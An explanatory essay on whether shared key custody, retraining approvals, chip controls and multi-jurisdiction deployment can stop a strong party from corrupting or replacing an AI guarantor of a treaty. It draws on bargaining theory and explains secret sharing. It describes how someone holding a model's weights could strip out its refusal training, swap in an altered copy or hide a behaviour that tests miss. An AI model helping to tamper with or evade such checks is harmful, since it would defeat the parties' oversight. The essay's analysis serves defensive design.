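# Can shared custody and hardware controls stop a strong party from replacing an AI that constrains it?

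## What an AI guarantor is and how a strong party could escape it

An AI guarantor is an AI system that two or more parties trust to uphold an agreement between them, even against a party that later wants to leave it. The parties could be companies, states or blocs of states. The guarantor could divide the income from a joint project, hold back a payment until both sides have delivered, or refuse to do work that the agreement forbids. For states, this is still theoretical, though researchers have worked on several versions.

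An AI guarantor addresses what economists and political scientists call a commitment problem, in which two parties could both gain from a deal but may not make it because neither can assure the other that it will keep its side later. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, count an actor as committed when going back on its word would be impossible or would leave it much worse off. They suggest that AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own towards a goal, could help because they can carry out promises whose conditions are too complicated for an ordinary contract.

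But the guarantor is software running on somebody's machines. If one party grows much stronger than both sides expected when they made the bargain, it will have a reason to get rid of the guarantor and quite possibly the means to do it.

### Two blocs and an equal split

Suppose that blocs A and B run a joint project that earns 100 units a year. They agree to take 50 each, and they entrust an AI with collecting the income, paying each bloc its half and refusing any instruction to do otherwise. When they sign, each bloc would get only about 40 without the bargain, because rivalry would waste part of the gain. Then A acquires more chips, better AI and a stronger army. Without the bargain, it could now expect 70 a year, which is its outside option, and B would be left with 10. A has become the strong principal, the party whose power has outgrown the bargain, and B is the counterparty, the party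 the AI guarantor protects. An exit is any step that frees A from the AI's constraint.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a similar example. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values half a cake at 20, a whole one at 30 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27 by their own beliefs, compared with 20 from an even split, so both prefer this policy beforehand. Once the cake turns out red, Bob gets nothing and would be better off with an even split. He can't do anything about it in the model, because he and Alice choose the robot's policy at the start and the robot carries it out. A real Bob with access to the robot could intervene at that point.

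*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) is the closest published proposal for states. Each state would deploy AI agents that follow its instructions except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi already recognize B's worry. They note that states that lag in AI might fear that a leading state will walk back its promises to share the benefits as the gap between them widens, and that treaty-following agents might make such promises nearly irrevocable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest call the same worry the power shift problem, because a commitment has to bind a future state that is far less constrained than the one that made it.

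The weaker side may also act before power shifts. Hammond and colleagues mention the hypothesis that Germany's concern about Russia's rising power was a major cause of the First World War, and that a credible Russian commitment not to expand its influence might have prevented it.

### Why a model is easier to tamper with than a judge

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers run the model on vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights to bring its output closer to what the developers want. Retraining continues this process on a finished model, usually with far less data, to change how it behaves. Training, retraining and everyday use all need AI chips, which are processors that perform enormous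 numbers of multiplications at once. Large developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres.

The weights are a file. A copy works exactly as well as the original, and making one costs next to nothing compared with training. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model or retrain it. Developers often teach a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding the answers that human or AI raters prefer, but Patell and Guest point out that anyone with access to the weights can cheaply undo this training. So even if B tested the guarantor on the day of signing and found that it refused to cheat, B would still need to know that nobody had altered it since.

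A could bribe or threaten a human judge, or have her dismissed. But unlike with an AI, it could not copy her and test the copy on thousands of cases to learn which breaches she would overlook, or rewrite her sense of fairness without her knowing. People also leak to the press and fear prosecution. Maas and Olasunkanmi list these as checks on treaty-breaking that a merely obedient AI agent would lack, and they cite experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than humans did.

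A state could also escape a guarantor by shutting it down. A state restrains its human agents mostly through what it can do to them afterwards, but an AI agent depends continuously on the state's computing infrastructure, so the state can halt it in the middle of a task. *Treaty-Following AI* uses this contrast to show that a state controls its AI agents closely enough to bear legal responsibility for them. That control is a weakness in a guarantor that is supposed to withstand the state.

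### Five ways out

If A's engineers can change the guarantor's weights, they can retrain it to obey A, using examples in which A's instructions override the equal split. With care, they can do this without damaging its other skills. B still sees a system with the same name and manner, and learns of the change only when its payments fall. If the guarantor also keeps the accounts, B does not learn of it even then.

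A could also copy the weights and remove the restraint from the copy. This is even harder to detect, because the original keeps running and passing B's inspections. B has no reason to accept the copy's rulings, but the copy has all the same abilities, so A can use it for any work that until now only the guarantor could do.

A cruder method is to seize the machines. Police or soldiers enter the data centre, and A gains the chips and perhaps the weights, while also cutting B off from the guarantor. B will certainly notice. Patell and Guest describe a similar problem with escrow, in which a third party holds valuable assets that a state forfeits if it breaks its word. A state strong enough to overrun its rivals might be strong enough to take the assets back by force. Their partial remedy is for the holder to destroy the assets as soon as it sees the attack begin, so that the attacker has to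 strike two targets at once.

The plainest objection to an AI guarantor is that A may not need to touch it, because A can stop obeying or consulting it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss commitment devices, which are mechanisms that enforce commitments. They observe that if such a device works by modifying an agent's weights so that the agent takes a certain action, the user could simply shut the agent down. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) makes the broader point that promises from agents that someone can start and terminate at will count only as cheap talk, since such agents may never acquire a stable reputation. A also doesn't have to switch anything off. *Treaty-Following AI* raises the possibility that a state could route a forbidden action through agents that belong to another government department.

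The objection is sound, but it applies to restraint that exists only inside the agent. The other devices that Chan and colleagues discuss rely on something outside the agent. In an escrow payment, a third party holds the money. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and it transfers funds when set conditions hold. If A has paid a deposit into such a contract, A cannot recover it by shutting down its own agent. But a smart contract is limited by the data it receives and the assets it can transfer. An agreement about the state of a building, for example, needs a reliable digital source for that information, and without one a smart contract is of no use. Much of what two blocs would bargain over lacks such a source.

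The same reasoning applies to A and B. A loses nothing by ignoring the guarantor if it can collect the project's income directly, but it stands to lose a lot if the income reaches it only through accounts or plants that the guarantor runs and that A cannot run without it. The guarantor's power over A therefore depends on how much A needs what the guarantor controls.

A can remove that need by replacing the guarantor with a new model that it trains or buys, or with human officials. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two nations deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI together, and notes that separate systems may look more attractive if the two cannot agree on a policy. That option remains after they sign, and a stronger A can return to it. It is also hard to rule out. In the setting that Patell and Guest describe, a rival would have to be confident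 that every highly capable system it knows of is harmless and that no others exist, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the other country. The guarantor could even contribute to its own replacement. An AI that refuses to break the bargain might still help with research that leads to a successor that would not refuse, and a weapon it helped invent would keep working without it.

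### What the four measures can reach

Four kinds of measures could make these exits harder. The parties can divide control of the weights among several custodians so that none can use or change the model alone. They can require several custodians to approve any retraining. They can also build joint controls into the chips or spread the guarantor's deployments over several jurisdictions.

| A's route | Divided weights | Approvals for retraining | Chip controls | Several jurisdictions |
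|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the guarantor | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Copy the weights, alter the copy | Yes | Only if the copy cannot run outside the approved machines | Yes, if A has no uncontrolled chips | No; more full copies mean more places to steal from |
| Seize the machines | Yes, if no site holds enough shares | No | Yes, if the chips lock or erase themselves | Yes, for machines beyond A's reach |
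| Cease to obey or consult | No | No | Only if A's other systems depend on the controlled chips | Only if A loses something it keeps abroad |
| Build or buy a substitute | No | No | Yes, if they limit what A can train or run | Only if A's own chips are abroad |

Dividing the weights and requiring approvals for retraining protect the guarantor itself, but they don't stop A from ignoring it or getting another. Chip controls and foreign sites can help against both, but only where they cover computing power or other assets that A wants for its own purposes. That asks much more of a strong state than joint custody of one model does. A will take whichever route is easiest, so even perfect custody of the weights does little to protect B if A can buy a good enough substitute.

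### Impossible, unprofitable or only slower

A "yes" in the table can mean that exit is impossible, that it is possible but never worth it, or that it only takes longer. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) draws part of this distinction by separating commitment devices that remove an option, such as a general burning his boats, from those that change the incentives, such as a penalty.

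If exit is impossible, A's wishes no longer matter. Patell and Guest call such a measure a foreclosure guarantee, and rivals confident that one was in place would have nothing left to fear. They do not think it is close. Making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests is an unsolved problem, and making the refusal persist through generations of successors is harder still. A guarantor that nobody can alter is also one that nobody can correct, so the same technique could lock in badly chosen principles. Hammond and colleagues give the extreme case of the Soviet Perimeter system, known as Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated. There would be little chance to override the system once something had triggered it, which made the threat both credible and dangerous.

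For A to be able to leave but never find it worthwhile, it must lose more by leaving than it gains. In the example, A would give up 50 to get 70, so the lost deposits, lost trade and retaliation would have to total more than 20 a year. A bargain is self-enforcing if every party prefers to keep it at every point in time, with no outside enforcer. But the penalty needed to keep A in the bargain grows as A's outside option improves. If that option rises to 90, the penalty must exceed 40. Patell and Guest expect this to be a serious obstacle, because a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy powerful AI has transformed, and an aggressive state could feign restraint until the penalty no longer hurts and then break its word.

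If A can exit, only more slowly, the bargain still ends, but B gains the exit delay, which is the time between A's first preparations and a working substitute. With the figures above, B gains 40 from each year of delay, because it receives 50 instead of 10, and A loses 20. That may be enough for B. Patell and Guest consider an escrow that returns its assets a set time after a state reaches a given level of AI. They grant that this would give the state's rivals only a finite window, but the rivals could use it to negotiate or catch up.

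Delay can also change A's decision. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model an AI agreement between two major states or blocs, either of which could defect and restart the race. Either side can suddenly leave an agreement that rests on verification, but the other can leave at once too if it detects the defection. That makes it harder for the defector to build a large lead, so there is less to gain from defecting. For A and B, the length of the delay therefore matters less than what B can do during it. If B sees the preparations and has time to respond, A's 70 may fall below 50, and A does better to stay. If B doesn't see them or can't respond, A still gets its 70, a little later.

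## When a party that grows stronger will still keep a bargain

Long before anyone proposed an AI guarantor, political scientists and economists studied why a state, ruler or firm would keep a promise after growing strong enough to break it. Most of their findings apply to A's choice about whether to keep its bargain with B.

### How both sides can lose a deal that both want

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states go to war at all. War harms both sides, so two states that agree on who would probably win should be able to divide whatever they are disputing instead of fighting. Suppose A would win 60% of the time and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. A can then expect 50% of the prize from a war and B 30%, so any split that gives A between 50% and 70% is better for both.

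Fearon finds two good reasons why rational leaders might fight anyway. They may hide how strong or determined they are, since each side can get better terms by misleading the other. Or they may face a commitment problem, even if neither side is hiding anything.

He shows how the commitment problem works with a model of preventive war. Every year A demands a share of a prize worth 1 a year, and B either accepts or fights. Whoever wins a war decides the split from then on. A's chance of winning is p1 this year and rises to p2 next year, where it stays. Both sides value income a year from now at d times the same income today, and a war costs B an amount c. B attacks in the first year if

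d·p2 − p1 > c(1 − d)²

To see why, take d = 0.9, so that 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today. Let A's chance of winning rise from 50% to 70% after the first year, and let a war subtract 1 from B's total. If B fights at once, it expects half of 10, less 1, which is 4. If it waits, a war in the second year would be worth only 30% of 10, less 1, which is 2. A knows this, so from then on it would leave B just 0.2 a year, which is also worth 2. The most A can offer B in the first year is the whole prize, which would bring B's total to 1 plus 0.9 × 2, or 2.8, so B fights. If the war also subtracts 1 from A's total, each side expects 4, when an even split for ever would have given each of them 5.

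B attacks in this model because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", as Fearon puts it, even though neither side is mistaken or unusually greedy. B knows how strong A is and what A wants, and A would prefer to avoid the war. A guarantor that could hold A to the even split in the second year would leave both better off, but that is also when A would have the most to gain from getting rid of the guarantor.

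The model treats each state as a single person and assumes that a war settles the matter permanently. Fearon thinks it only partly fits Germany's fear of Russia before 1914. A Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would, in his view, have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, but German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. He concludes that fear of Russia made them more willing to risk a war but probably did not cause one by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his argument to a state about to build superintelligence and predicts that the commitment problem will add significantly to the risk of war.

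Fearon also mentions that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength, because its rivals then have less reason to attack. Under the old European balance of power, states that won territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A could do something similar with chips or AI models, if it were willing.

### Large and sudden shifts

Powell (2006) generalizes Fearon's result in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Each side can secure part of the prize by acting alone, for instance by going to war. The two amounts add up to less than the whole prize because fighting destroys some of it, and the two sides save the difference by agreeing. Bargaining breaks down if the amount the rising side can secure alone grows by more than this saving from one round to the next. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize and both sides are patient, this happens when the rising side's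 chance of winning increases by more than 25 percentage points between rounds.

The value of exit to A is what it can secure without B. If A can copy the weights and use them the next day, that value may jump within a single round. If A needs years to build a substitute, the value starts lower and rises more slowly.

Sudden jumps in power are a particular danger when the parties are bargaining over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, and Fearon attributes this largely to a fear that Stalin would use them to press for more. In a later model by Fearon, which Powell reworks, the two sides never fight as long as each small concession changes the balance of power only a little. They may fight if a small concession changes it a lot, as when a strip of land includes a mountain pass. Powell finds that the jump has to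 be fairly large, again about 25 points if war destroys a fifth of the prize. Divided weights are more like the mountain pass, because the last share a party needs takes it from being unable to run the model at all to having the whole model.

Powell compares agreements of this kind to binding arbitration, which saves two firms the cost of going to court but is of little use if the loser can refuse to comply. An AI guarantor that A can ignore has the same weakness.

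B also has to want the bargain to continue, and protecting it may be expensive. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, which Powell cites, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that it might then have to consider starting the war at the best moment. B faces a milder version of this choice. Custodians, inspectors and foreign data centres cost money every year, and if they cost B more than what they protect is worth, B will be the one to give up.

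### Why a ruler would accept limits

Within a country, courts can hold most people to their promises, but they have more trouble with the people who control the courts. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that those who hold political power cannot bind themselves by contract, because there is no higher authority to enforce it. Citizens could offer a ruler money to drop a harmful policy, and both might gain, but the ruler could take the money and keep the policy. If the guarantor runs on A's machines and under A's laws, A is in the ruler's position.

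The people who run A may also gain from an exit that harms the country. Powell models a state whose ruling faction is more likely to stay in office if it fights and wins. Suppose that A's governing party gets 70% of A's income when it is in office and 30% when it is not. Under the bargain, A earns 50 and the party has an even chance of staying in office, so the party expects 25. If leaving the bargain would earn A only 45 but raise the party's chance of staying in office to 90%, the party would expect almost 30, so it would leave even though A as a whole would earn less.

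Some rulers do respect limits. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that constitutional limits last only if officials find it in their interest to respect them. He treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, who have to act together against a breach but struggle to do so on their own because their situations differ.

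The same difficulty arises if a third bloc, C, also deals with A. If only B retaliates against a breach, A gets its 70. If B and C both retaliate, A gets 40, so it does better to keep the bargain and get 50. But A could pay C 10 a year not to retaliate and still have 60. B is then safe only if C refuses the money, perhaps because C expects to be A's next target.

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) extends this reasoning to societies with no central enforcer. Its main idea, as quoted on the economics website Econlib, is that a central institution decides which acts count as breaches and ordinary people enforce the rules. People will take part and act together only if the rules are general, public, clear, stable and known in advance.

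An AI guarantor could be the institution that decides whether A has broken the bargain. It would need no power over A's money or machines, as long as B and C believed that it still applied the same rules as on the day of signing. Each would then expect the other to act when it announced a breach. This makes joint custody of the weights more useful than it looked earlier. Custody can't stop A from ignoring a verdict, but it can stop A from changing the verdict, which may be what leads B and C to act together.

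A may even want such a body. Myerson's game-theoretic account of the constitutional state concerns leaders who need supporters to win power but are tempted not to pay them afterwards. A leader who answers to nobody can recruit only limited support, because people foresee that temptation. He does better by organizing his supporters into a court that could bring him down. A therefore has a reason to accept a strong guarantor while it needs partners, but that reason weakens if powerful AI lets A do without them.

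History is not encouraging either. In a paper presented by PolicyEd, Mittal and Weingast cite research by Elkins and colleagues that found most new constitutions fail and the median democracy lasts only sixteen years.

### Hostages

B can also hold something that A values. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), Oliver Williamson applied the old practice of exchanging hostages to business. If a firm gives its partner an asset that the firm will lose by breaking their contract, the partner has a reason to trust the firm even if no court can enforce the contract.

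The hostage should be worth a great deal to the firm that gives it and very little to the partner that holds it. A partner that wants the asset may be tempted to claim a false breach as an excuse to keep it. AI chips held in another country make poor hostages because almost anyone can use them.

A hostage also has to keep its value as A grows richer. Patell and Guest speculate about adding to it as the economy grows, or choosing things that powerful AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government seems unlikely to give up world domination for the sake of historical artefacts.

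### What a delay is worth

To find how long an exit would have to take for A to stay, suppose that A earns s a year while it stays in the bargain. If it leaves, it immediately forfeits something worth K, such as a hostage or a deposit. For the next D years, while it builds a substitute for the guarantor, it earns b a year, which is less than s because B has stopped cooperating. After that it permanently earns w a year, its outside option. As in Fearon's model, A values income a year from now at d times the same income today.

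Staying for ever is worth s/(1 − d) today. Leaving is worth b(1 − d^D)/(1 − d) for the years of delay, plus d^D·w/(1 − d) for all the years after them, minus K. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives the condition for staying:

s ≥ b(1 − d^D) + d^D·w − K(1 − d)

If s = 50, as before, with b = 30, d = 0.9 and no forfeit, staying is worth 500 to A. When w is 70 and the delay is four years, leaving is worth about 562, with 103 from the years of delay and 459 from the years after, so A leaves. An eight-year delay lowers the total to about 472 (171 plus 301), so A stays.

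| Years of delay | A stays if w is below about (no forfeit) | Forfeit needed if w is 70 | Forfeit needed if w is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 200 | 400 |
| 4 | 60 | 62 | 194 |
| 8 | 76 | None | 58 |
| 12 | 101 | None | None |

A delay before A can leave reduces the forfeit needed to keep it in the bargain. If A could leave overnight for a w of 70, the forfeit would have to be 200, which is four years of A's income from the bargain. If leaving takes four years, a forfeit of 62 is enough. B may therefore be able to secure the bargain with a forfeit that A would agree to.

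However, any fixed delay fails once w has grown enough, and A can predict this. Suppose w starts at 50 and grows by 5% a year. If A puts off its exit for a year, it earns 50 instead of 30 that year but waits a year longer for w. A does best to start leaving as soon as the w it expects when the substitute is ready exceeds the figure in the table. With a delay of four years, A starts at once. With eight years it starts after one year, and with twelve years after three. So a much longer delay barely changes when A starts to leave, but A becomes free of the guarantor later, after nine or fifteen years instead of four.

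The figures also depend on A being rather impatient. With d at 0.9, A would accept a benefit 10% smaller to get it a year sooner. If d is 0.99, even a delay of twelve years keeps A in the bargain only while w is below about 53. A government that plans for generations might accept twelve lean years, but a leader who faces an election in four might not, because somebody else would enjoy the benefits.

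A can also shorten the delay by preparing in secret, because D in the formula counts only the years when A has neither B's cooperation nor a substitute. Suppose the work takes twelve years and A can hide the first eight. A still collects its 50 during those eight years, minus the cost of the hidden work, and then goes only four years without cooperation or a substitute. The level of w at which A leaves falls from 101 to about 60. B therefore gains as much from detecting the work early as from slowing it down.

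B can also use the delay to make leaving less attractive. If w is 90 and the delay is eight years, A will leave. But A does better to stay if it expects w to fall to 70 by the time the substitute is ready, because B will have spent those years catching up in AI, finding allies or moving its trade elsewhere. A measure that only slows A down can therefore make the bargain self-enforcing.

A has to believe that B would really do this, though. Fearon points out that the weaker side has its own commitment problem. If B could commit to fighting later instead of accepting worse terms, it would not lose bargaining power as A grew. But when the time comes, B may prefer to give in.

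One remedy is to make the response automatic. Patell and Guest describe such a mechanism in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any participant could notify the United Nations Security Council of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic response doesn't depend on B's courage at the time. But it may punish A for a breach that never happened, and the heavier the punishment, the more certain A will want to be that nobody can fake the evidence.

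A and B could also change the split. If A can get 70 elsewhere and B only 10, staying together still yields 20 units more than separating. B would rather give A 71 and keep 29 than lose the bargain. An AI that always insists on an equal split could therefore destroy an agreement that both sides would have been glad to revise. A delay helps B negotiate. With a w of 70 and a delay of four years, leaving is worth the same to A as a steady income of about 56, so B would have to offer slightly more than 56 instead of slightly more than 70. Even a delay too short to preserve the original bargain can save B a lot of money.

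### Can a strong state prove that it will hold back?

So far, we have assumed that B knows what A wants. Patell and Guest drop this assumption in their study of how the United States could reassure its rivals. Besides the power shift problem, they describe a type shift problem, in which a state's intentions can change because new leaders take over or because power changes the existing leaders. A promise that was sincere when the state made it may therefore not stay sincere.

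Their models have three steps. First, state A sends a costly signal of size m. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but B does not. Next, B decides whether to start a preventive war, which lowers each side's payoff by c. If B does not attack, A gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it. Using it is worth V_D to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, and it lowers B's payoff by V_B, which is larger than c. If A holds back, both get zero.

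The signal's effect depends on when A loses m. Suppose A loses m only if it breaks its promise, which Patell and Guest, following a 1997 article by Fearon, call tying hands. An aggressive A that breaks its promise gets V_D − m, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least V_D. If m is that large, both kinds of A make the promise and keep it, so B has no reason to attack, even though it still doesn't know which kind of A it faces.

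This condition matches the table's condition for an exit without delay. A w of 70 instead of 50 is worth an extra 20 a year forever, or 200 today, so A must stand to lose 200. Patell and Guest's models have no exit delay. If using the advantage took time, V_D would be smaller, and a smaller penalty would be enough.

Things are worse if A pays m whether or not it attacks, because the expense then doesn't change its choice between holding back and attacking. The expense could still help if only a restrained state were willing to pay it, but an aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding an early war, because it wants to survive until it can dominate. If V_D = 60 and c = 20, an aggressive A would pay up to 80 to prevent the war, since it would otherwise lose 20 and miss out on 60. A restrained A would pay at most 20, so any price high enough to put off the aggressive state would also put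 off the restrained one. The result is the same if A pays in instalments, as a country does when it maintains a military base abroad.

With an AI guarantor, much of what A might do to look trustworthy is spending of this kind. A could pay for the data centre or fund years of research into making the guarantor reliable. B should welcome the results, but it can't conclude from the spending that A will keep the bargain.

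Patell and Guest are more hopeful about costs that A pays in advance and recovers if it behaves well, such as assets in escrow. In their model, these require m to be at least V_D, just as tying hands does. Their practical advantage is that an escrow agent already holds the assets. A reputational penalty depends on voters who will punish their leaders for cheating a foreign rival, or on other countries that can still hurt a state with overwhelming power, and both may be absent. However, escrow does not reduce the amount that A has to hand over.

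A promise with a penalty for breaking it can also reveal what kind of state A is, but only if an aggressive A believes that leaving its advantage unused is dangerous, perhaps because a rival will soon catch up. It must fear this at least as much as an early war. If the penalty is also at least V_D + c, an aggressive A would rather fight at once than make the promise, so B can trust any state that does make it. This offers limited reassurance, because the signal works by provoking an aggressive A into war.

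Patell and Guest model the type shift problem by supposing that a restrained A turns aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage. B stays peaceful only if p is no more than c/V_B. With c = 20 and V_B = 100, B accepts a risk of up to 20%.

Patell and Guest present this as a way tying hands can fail, but that requires a further assumption. If the penalty is at least V_D, an aggressive A also holds back, so a change of character makes no difference. The change matters if B was relying on A's good character, or if the new leaders value dominance at more than m. B therefore has reason to set the penalty high enough to deter the worst government A might plausibly get.

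### What rivals don't know

All these results are pessimistic partly because B is certain that A will gain an overwhelming advantage. Patell and Guest reply that real rivals would be much less sure. They may doubt that AI can give any country such an advantage, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would use it to destroy them. Measures might be enough to reassure a rival with doubts even if they could never reassure one certain of all three.

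Suppose B sees an even chance that such an advantage is possible, an even chance that A will get it if it is possible, and an even chance that A will use it against B if A gets it. The risk is then one in eight, or 12.5%. That is below the 20% that B will accept, so B stays peaceful even though A has proved nothing. But if defeat would cost B 1,000 instead of 100, B would accept only 2%, and A would have to do far more to reassure it. A war between nuclear powers would also cost much more than 20, which would raise the threshold again.

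Patell and Guest also expect regular diplomacy to help with changing intentions, because it gives rivals fresh evidence about the current government. They don't think diplomacy would be enough by itself, since a government can easily claim intentions it doesn't have, and rivals may learn too late how A behaves with overwhelming power.

They add that rivals may need reassurance only for a time, because B may expect to catch up in AI or find another source of strength. In that case, a delay could be as good as a permanent constraint. If A's lead will last eight years and building a substitute for the guarantor would take ten, A would go through ten lean years and finish after its lead had ended. A would do better not to start, provided it can't hide the work and its lead doesn't help it finish sooner.

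## Dividing control of the weights and of retraining

The most direct way for A to corrupt the guarantor is to change its weights, which is harder if several custodians share control of them. The mathematics of dividing a secret among custodians is old and reliable, but it protects stored weights much better than it protects a running model.

### How to divide a key

A and B would usually encrypt the weights, so that no one can read them without the key, and then divide the key instead of the weights. This is convenient because a key is only a few dozen bytes long, while the weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes.

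Secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, is a better way to divide the key than cutting it in half. It avoids two problems with halving the key, which are that each custodian would know half of it and that losing either half would make the weights useless.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random number, say 5, and uses it to draw the line 7 + 5x. The arithmetic is modulo 17, so the dealer subtracts 17 from any result of 17 or more until it is below 17. Custodian 1 receives the value of the line at x = 1, which is 12. Custodian 2 receives the value at x = 2, which is 17 and so becomes 0. Custodian 3 receives the value at x = 3, which is 22 and so becomes 5. The dealer then destroys the key and the line.

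Custodians 1 and 3 can recover the key because two points determine a line. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the value changes from 12 to 5, which is a change of −7, or 10 modulo 17. The line therefore rises by 5 per step, so the key, its value at x = 0, is 12 − 5 = 7.

Without the other shares, custodian 1 knows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. For each possible key from 0 to 16, exactly one line passes through this point, and all of these lines are equally likely, so the share reveals nothing about the key. To require k custodians instead of two, the dealer uses a curve that takes k points to determine. With this k-of-n threshold, any k of the n custodians can act together, and any smaller group learns nothing about the key.

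A thief might steal one share this year and another in five years. To stop those shares from revealing the key together, the custodians can regularly add a new random line that equals 0 at x = 0. If they add 4x, their shares become 16, 8 and 0, and the key is still 7. But a thief who combines custodian 1's old share of 12 with custodian 3's new share of 0 gets 1 instead of 7.

Somebody still has to assemble the key to use it, and whoever does can keep a copy. If A's engineers see the whole key even once, dividing it no longer protects B.

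### Approving a change without assembling the key

The custodians can avoid assembling the key if each does part of the calculation with their own share. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) demonstrates this for decryption. Three sites fitted a survival model to lymphoma data, and every site had to help decrypt each combined result. The estimates differed from an ordinary calculation's by less than two trillionths.

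Threshold signatures apply the same idea to approvals. A digital signature is a number computed from a document and a private key. Only the holder of the private key can produce it, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. With a threshold signature, each custodian computes a partial signature from their share of the private key, and any k partial signatures combine into one complete signature.

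The numbers above show how this can work. Suppose each file has a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and signing the file means multiplying its fingerprint by the key. If the fingerprint is 4 and the key is 7, the signature is 28, or 11 modulo 17. Also working modulo 17, custodian 1 computes 12 × 4 = 14 and custodian 3 computes 5 × 4 = 3. The line through 14 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 3 passes through 11 at x = 0, so they have produced the signature without either learning the key. In this simplified version, anyone could find the key by dividing 11 by 4, so real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody knows how to reverse.

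Now suppose that the guarantor misreads a new kind of invoice and B wants to retrain it. There are five custodians, and four must approve any change. The request could go through these steps:

1. B's engineers submit a proposal containing the fingerprint of the current weights, the training data, the training program and the tests that the new model should pass.
2. Each custodian's own experts look for examples that would teach the guarantor something other than how to read invoices.
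3. If at least four custodians sign the proposal, protected machines decrypt the weights and run exactly that training.
4. The custodians test the new model on invoices, on old disputes and on attempts to make it cheat.
5. If at least four sign the new model's fingerprint, the machines replace the old weights with the new ones.

The custodians have to sign twice because they can't reliably predict from the data how a model will behave after training. The second signature proves that four of them approved this file, but not that the file is safe. If someone has hidden a behaviour that none of the tests triggers, the custodians will sign the file anyway. Signatures also matter only on machines that refuse to run unsigned weights, such as those with chips that check for a signature first.

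*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar arrangement called model locking. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and a central or multilateral body would decide whether to release the key. The proposal presents locking as a way to delay or gate deployment, not a complete safeguard, but notes that releasing a locked model without permission would be a clear breach. That clarity could be as useful to B as the lock itself, because it would help B and C retaliate together.

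### What a threshold of four out of five means

If k of n custodians must approve a change to the guarantor, any n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing. Raising k therefore makes it harder for A to change the guarantor but easier for A to stop others from changing it.

| Threshold | Custodians needed to change the model | Custodians needed to block a change | Lost shares that end all changes |
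|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of four, A needs four custodians to corrupt the guarantor but only two to block a repair. The two middle columns always add up to six, so raising the threshold makes corruption harder and obstruction easier.

A lost share has the same effect as a permanent refusal. If a fire destroys one share, the other four custodians can still act and can issue a replacement. If a second share is lost before they do, nobody can change the model again. The guarantor may keep running, but if the custodians also need those shares to decrypt its weights after a restart, the next power cut could end the bargain.

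The threshold also determines how many custodians A must bribe, and so how much it can offer each one. With the earlier figures, an outside option of 70 makes leaving worth an extra 200 to A. If A controls two custodians and needs two more to free itself, it could offer each of them up to 100. To be deterred, each would have to stand to lose more than that by accepting. If A's outside option rises to 90, the maximum bribe doubles.

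### Why a running model is harder to protect

Encrypted weights in storage are fairly safe because nobody has to read them. But to answer a question, a computer has to multiply numbers from the question by the weights, and ordinary chips can only do this with unencrypted weights. Whoever controls the machine while it does this may be able to copy the weights.

One solution is to compute on shares, so that the weights never appear in readable form. Suppose two servers hold a weight of 7 as the shares 10 and 14, which add up to 24, or 7 modulo 17. They hold another weight of 5 as the shares 2 and 3. To add the weights, each server adds its own two shares without sending anything to the other, giving 12 and 17. These add up to 29, or 12 modulo 17, which is the sum of 7 and 5.

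Multiplication is harder because, as *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) explains, it combines numbers that different servers hold. For example, the product (10 + 14) × (2 + 3) includes 10 × 3 and 14 × 2. The usual solution is for a dealer to give the servers shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product. To multiply x by y, the servers reveal x − a and y − b to each other, which gives away nothing about x or y because a and b are random. They can then work out shares of the answer using only additions and multiplications by known numbers. This takes one exchange of messages. Steps that are not just additions and multiplications, such as checking whether a number is negative, require far more communication, and a language model performs vast numbers of them.

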